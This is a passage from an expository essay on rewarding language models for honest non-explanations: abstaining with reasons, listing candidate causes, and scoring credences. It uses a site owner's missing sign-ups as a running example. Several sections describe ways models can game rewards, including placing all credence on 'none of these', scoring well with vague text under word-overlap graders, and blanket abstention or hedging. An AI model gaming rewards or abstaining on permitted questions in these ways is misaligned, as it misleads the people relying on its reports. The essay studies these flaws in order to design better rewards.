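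Terven and colleagues also tried their methods on a second set of questions, without further training. Every method scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have done better. Part of the problem was that the grading required an exact match. A person who reviewed 150 replies from both sets found that 40 marked as errors were right. With those corrections, the trained filter's score on the second set rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which may be no worse than always abstaining.

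All of these tests trained models on one set of short questions and tested them on another. Nearly every question had a known answer, and the model needed to abstain only when it didn't know that answer or couldn't work it out. The modified HotpotQA is closest to the owner's situation because the evidence is sometimes missing, but a correct answer still exists, and a model that guesses it gets full credit. None of these studies trained a model on figures that had fallen by chance or on a list of causes that left out the true one.

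The right score for an explanation is also harder to define. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or offer a guess with confidence near 0. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a language model judge may give credit to vague wording, which weakens the incentive to report an honest confidence. Such a judge could mark the owner's model right for writing "it may have been the form, among other things", whatever the hosting company's log contained.

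## Can a reward make a model state what it cannot explain?

"I don't know" may be an honest answer to the owner's question, but it doesn't help her. A better reply would admit that the cause is unknown and also tell her what the evidence shows, which causes are still possible and what to check next. Researchers have trained models to produce parts of such a reply, but a reward for all of it is still only a proposal.

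### What the reply should contain

At four o'clock on the third low Tuesday, before the log arrives, a good reply to the owner would have five parts:

| Part | In the owner's case |
|---|---|
| What was observed | 20 sign-ups on each of three Tuesdays, not the usual 30. The form hangs on one phone. Nobody has checked the counting script or the visitor report. |
| Causes considered | A broken form, a run of foreign holidays, chance |
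| What each fails to explain | A broken form doesn't explain why other days are normal. The holidays would have to fall on three Tuesdays in a row. Chance would rarely produce two more counts this low. |
| Probability of an unlisted cause | About 15% |
| What evidence would decide | The log. About ten failed submissions on each low Tuesday, and few on other days, would point to the form. |

The first part guards against a false assumption. If the reply lists what nobody has checked, the owner may think of the counting script before she pays for a new form.

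The second part shows whether the model considered more than one explanation. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how language models diagnose faults in cloud systems, counts a diagnosis as premature if the model settles on a definite cause after considering fewer than two reasonable alternatives. A model could meet that standard by padding its list, so the reply should also give the evidence against each cause.

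No formula gives the 15%, for the same reason that the food inspector couldn't calculate a likelihood for "something else". The owner can at least compare that figure with her record of four missed causes in 20 drops.

She can use the last part to decide which evidence to wait for. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models people as keeping several hypotheses in mind and asking the questions that best distinguish between them. Sorting the missing sign-ups by country wouldn't distinguish a Brazilian holiday from a faulty Portuguese form, but checking the log would, because its contents would differ depending on the cause.

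Some diagnostic software already produces reports like this. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, a tool that looks for faults in data-center networks and abstains when all five of its checks are inconclusive. Its report lists the sources that lacked fresh data, the undecided checks, every part of the network with partial signals, and the last update times, so an engineer can see whether to repair a sensor or look for a subtler fault. Missing data accounts for about 60% of its abstentions and conflicting signals for about 39%.

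### Working out what each cause predicts

To say what a cause fails to explain, or what evidence would settle the question, a model has to work out what the owner would see if that cause were the real one. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found that language models are bad at this. They gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block genes and watch three traits before naming the fault and proposing a fix. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 found a working fix for all 20 but named the right fault in only 11.

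The models usually had the evidence they needed. In 91% of the sessions where an experiment could rule out a rival fault, the model ran at least one such experiment before deciding, but it named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

To locate the problem, the researchers gave all seven models the same 43 records of past experiments. When a record included the predictions for each of two candidate faults, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to derive the predictions themselves, they were right 51% to 74% of the time.

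They also tended to treat useless results as evidence. When two faults predicted almost the same outcome, the models correctly answered that the result didn't help in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. A model with this habit might tell the owner that her missing Brazilian sign-ups are evidence for the form rather than the holiday.

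For 7 of the 60 organisms in the full study, no permitted experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival. The models had to name one fault anyway, so the study didn't test whether they would recognize that the evidence couldn't settle the question. Such cases would make good training material because a developer knows the correct reply, which is that two candidates remain and no available test can distinguish them.

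### Rewarding a correct reason

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward a model for saying what is missing. One of their examples is a math problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. A model can invent a value for y, abstain and blame something irrelevant, or abstain and point out that y has no definition. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores are:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
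|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right reason | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with another reason | −1 | 0.3 |

They started with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters and first trained it on 4,600 sample replies written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. These are the results on about 2,900 test questions:

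| Version | Right, if answerable | Abstained, if unanswerable | Abstained with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Sample replies only | 55.4% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Rewards only | 53.3% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, but no reward for the reason | 55.9% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The model learned to give reasons mostly from the sample replies. The reward for a correct reason added only about five percentage points, and the model wrongly abstained on 20% of answerable questions, up from 17%. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy on those questions. Prompting can also achieve much of the same result. A Qwen model about ten times larger, with five examples in its prompt and no extra training, gave the right reason for 60% of the unanswerable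 questions.

Like the reward that Shi and colleagues used, this one still encourages guessing on hard problems. If a model has no chance of solving a problem that is 40% likely to be unanswerable, abstaining with a perfect reason has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while a wild guess scores 0. The penalty for needless abstention is still useful, because without it the model abstained on 36% of the answerable questions. But the reward would suit the owner's question better at four o'clock, when the log is missing, than at six, when the log is available but the model may fail to interpret it.

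A system can also learn to give reasons without a reward. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked on an assistant for online merchants in which one model passes requests to smaller, specialized ones. They trained the smaller models on examples of good replies. When a model should abstain, the example gives one of four categories (an ambiguous request, missing input, a missing capability or the wrong specialist) and a short reason. One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The old system searched for customer tags with those words and reported that there were no such customers. The new one replied that it had no filters for gender or age.

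Training raised the smaller models' share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, while describing the four categories in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5%. Experts who reviewed 2,000 real requests rated 84% of the new system's final replies as successful, compared with 71.5% of the old system's. When the new system abstained, it was right 93% of the time, but it abstained on only 70% of the requests that called for abstention.

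These merchants are in a similar position to the owner, but they asked for data rather than causes. Almost all of the gain came from requests to find groups of customers. On questions about shop performance, where the model should have abstained on fewer than 2% of requests, answer quality stayed at 75%.

### Checking an explanation piece by piece

"You lost ten sign-ups because the form broke" is true only if the form was broken on Tuesday, visitors reached it, and about ten of them failed to submit it. A model could check each of these claims separately and abstain if any lacks evidence.

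*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) describes a system of this kind for scientific claims that involves no training. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A second, smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. The system accepts the claim if the evidence supports every critical condition, rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them, and otherwise answers that there is not enough information. It can also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold.

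Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstaining often halved the error rate, but their detailed figures are less encouraging. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, about 60% of the answers were wrong when the system answered everything, and about 51% when it withheld the least confident fifth. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth slightly raised the error rate with all six language models they tried. The confidence measure may be part of the reason, because it depends on the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so a claim can get a high score even when another condition has no evidence. For an explanation, a score based on the condition with the weakest evidence would be a better guide.

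Another result shows how little the SciFact test can establish. With the evidence check turned off, the system defaults to a noncommittal answer, and its accuracy was 100%. The correct label for every claim in the test must therefore have been "not enough information", and a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the full system. The test still shows that a system designed to detect missing evidence failed to detect it about 60% of the time.

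### Scoring the steps of an explanation

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, reward the way a model reasons toward an explanation as well as the explanation itself. The reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

Reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

Coverage is the share of the observed details that the reasoning connects to the chosen explanation. Direction is 1 if the model reasons from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it does some of each. Another language model scores both.

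In one test problem, Brad gazes into a fountain, then walks away whistling. The model has to choose whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only for correctness chose the star. It explained that tall buildings hid the sky, so Brad must have seen the star reflected in the water. The model trained with the full reward chose the penny, because people throw coins into fountains.

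The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 problems and tested them on 11 other kinds of task, from murder mysteries to debugging. Training with the full reward raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over training for correctness alone. It did better than both on every task with every model.

However, this reward is for better explanations, not for admitting that there isn't a good one. A wrong explanation that covers every detail and reasons in the approved direction scores 0.67, while a right one that does neither scores 0.33. Rewarding coverage may also encourage a model to explain details that don't need explaining. If the owner mentions her spring redesign, a reply that uses it in the explanation could score higher than one that leaves it out.

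A more basic problem with the direction score is that the judge's instructions treat it as a flaw to assume an explanation and then check whether it predicts the observations. Estimating a likelihood for Bayes' rule requires that step, and Gogleva and colleagues found that models are very bad at it. A reward for non-explanations should give credit for it.

### Scoring the four possibilities

A reward could instead score the credences in the reply. The Brier score for a list of possibilities is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. Each credence is compared with 1 if that possibility was the true one and with 0 if it wasn't. Suppose one model reports 0.90 for the form, 0.05 for the holiday, 0.03 for chance and 0.02 for something unlisted, and another reports the owner's 0.50, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15. If the form was broken, the first model scores:

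(1 − 0.90)² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02² ≈ 0.01

The other results are:

| True explanation | Confident report | Cautious report |
|---|---|---|
| Broken form | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Holiday | 1.71 | 0.77 |
| Chance | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| Something unlisted | 1.77 | 1.07 |
| Average, if the owner's credences are accurate | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The confident report wins if the form was broken and loses heavily otherwise.

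The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest credences, but it doesn't reward a useful list. If the model writes its own list, it can name no causes and put 100% on "none of these". An empty list can't contain the true cause, so the model is guaranteed a perfect score of 0. It could do the same with a list of absurd causes, such as a curse on the website.

Damani and colleagues proved that credit for a correct answer removes the similar incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, provided that the scoring rule is bounded and the credit is large enough. The same remedy works for lists. Suppose a model earns a bonus B if the true explanation is on its list, and loses its Brier score. If it moves probability p from "something else" to a named cause, leaving r for "something else", its expected reward changes by:

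B × p − 2 × p × r = p × (B − 2r)

With a bonus of 2, a model gains by naming any cause that might be right, because r is always below 1. With a bonus of 1, it gains only if less than half of the probability remains on "something else", so a model facing a real mystery would do better to list nothing. The bonus doesn't depend on the credences, so the model still has a reason to report them honestly. But a bonus of 2 would encourage endless lists, so the developer would have to limit their length and refuse credit for entries like "a technical problem".

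The developer can instead fix the list in advance, which closes the loophole completely. The model then can't get credit for thinking of the newsletter.

Nobody has tested this reward on unexplained events, but Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. For questions with only one right answer, the confidences could add up to at most 1, so the remainder served as a credence that the right answer was not listed.

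On the modified HotpotQA questions, one of the model's three answers was right for 27% of questions, compared with 23% for a copy trained to give one answer and then prompted for three. But the model's total confidence in its three answers was off by an average of 44 percentage points. Its three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the list usually didn't contain the right answer. The researchers note that training could in principle have corrected this, but it didn't.

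A model like that would give the owner a near-zero probability for an unlisted cause. Requiring it to include a probability for "something else" might help. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that prompting models for a probability distribution over possible answers produced better calibration than prompting for a single confidence. It is not yet known whether this would also improve a model's estimate of how likely the unlisted causes are.

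### Where the correct answers would come from

All of these scores require someone to know the true explanation, but for real anomalies, often nobody ever learns it. Developers can get known answers in several ways, each with its own bias.

Trainers can generate random data, such as sales figures in which no fall has a special cause, so that the right reply is "chance". But a model may learn to recognize simulated noise instead of learning to judge real figures.

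They can also take a solved case and withhold the cause, either by removing it from the list or by deleting the record that identified it. The proportion of such cases matters because, if the true cause is missing from half the training lists, a model can earn a good Brier score by giving 50% to "something else" whatever the evidence. The owner's record suggests 20%. Developers would have to vary the proportion and tell the model something about it, for example by including a record of past surprises in the prompt.

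A third source is cases that somebody solved later. They are probably easier than unsolved cases, so a model trained on them may put too little probability on the catch-all. Some of their labels will also be wrong. If the owner rebuilds her form and sign-ups recover, she will probably record "broken form" as the cause, but sign-ups may have recovered because the newsletter restored its link that week. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms but misdiagnosed nine of them, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

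Official investigations offer a way to include unsolved cases. Reports on aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server outages often end with "cause undetermined", and *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) uses these verdicts as labels for teaching models when to name a cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the official cause in 84% of the test cases. But 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it, and it named a definite cause in 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left open. A verdict of "undetermined" depends partly on the investigators' standards and budget, but it comes from people who examined the evidence closely.

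Another option is a judge that doesn't need the answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model calibrated on about a hundred labeled examples estimated the probability that a math solution was correct. Training a small Qwen model with this judge worked about as well as training it with the answer key. When the model trained on problems it mostly failed, the judge still helped, but the answer key worked better. Unsolved anomalies are likely to be harder than those problems, and a judge that can't solve them either may reward whatever sounds right.

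Some parts of a non-explanation can be scored without knowing the true cause. The owner may never learn why sign-ups fell, but at six she will know what the log contains. A developer could reward a model for its forecast of the log, such as a 55% chance that it lists at least five failures on each low Tuesday. The forecast also tests whether the model can work out what the log would show under each possible cause. This proposal is limited because a model can predict the log well and still misjudge the cause.

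For cases built by a developer, *DataTrace* (2026) defines the smallest set of observations that separates the true cause from every decoy, and proposes using it to shape training rewards. A model would then get credit for seeking those observations. The definition covers only the decoys that the developer thought of, so it does not solve the problem of unconceived alternatives.

### Fluent stories, hedging and lost ideas

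Automatic graders may score a plausible explanation higher than a true one. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model had to explain why file uploads failed. It blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, but the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Its answer still scored well because the metrics counted words it shared with the correct report. Many such reports have the form "A due to B", so a model can match half the text by repeating the symptom.

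Grading the parts of the reply separately would partly solve this. A program can check whether the true cause is on the list and calculate the Brier score without reading any prose. The account of what each cause fails to explain still needs a judge, but the developer can give that judge the correct predictions for each cause. In the experiments on simulated organisms, models that couldn't derive the predictions themselves were nearly always right when given them. This approach hasn't yet been tested for grading explanations.

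Models may also learn hedging as a style. Salimi and colleagues considered rewarding words like "probably" and "might" but decided against it, because a model could add them without reasoning any better. Such words still became more common in the model whose reasoning they analyzed, rising from 0.87 to 1.37 per response. The increase could reflect better judgment or only a change in style. We can't tell which from this study, because language models counted the words and graded the reasoning.

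Scoring the numbers only partly avoids this problem. A model that gives 25% to each of the owner's four possibilities always has a Brier score of 0.75, compared with an expected 0.64 for her more informative credences. The difference is small, so a model might give the same cautious report every time, as other models learned to abstain on everything. Asking the owner's question with and without the log would show whether it does this.

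A model trained to admit ignorance might stop proposing ideas that lack support but could be right. Wegener's theory of continental drift would have seemed unsupported to most geologists in 1912. A bonus for including the true cause in its list encourages the model to propose unlikely explanations, as long as it gives them low credences. For example, it could list "a newsletter dropped its link" at 3% without telling the owner that this is what happened.

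There is some evidence that rewards can widen a model's range of ideas. Puri and colleagues tested models on medical cases where several diagnoses could be acceptable. They compared 30 diagnoses from a model trained to give three at a time with 30 from a model trained to give one. On average, the first set contained about eight different diagnoses and the second about four. However, the first choice of the model trained to give three was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the other model. It would therefore be worse for an owner who reads only the first diagnosis, but probably better for one who is willing to check all three.
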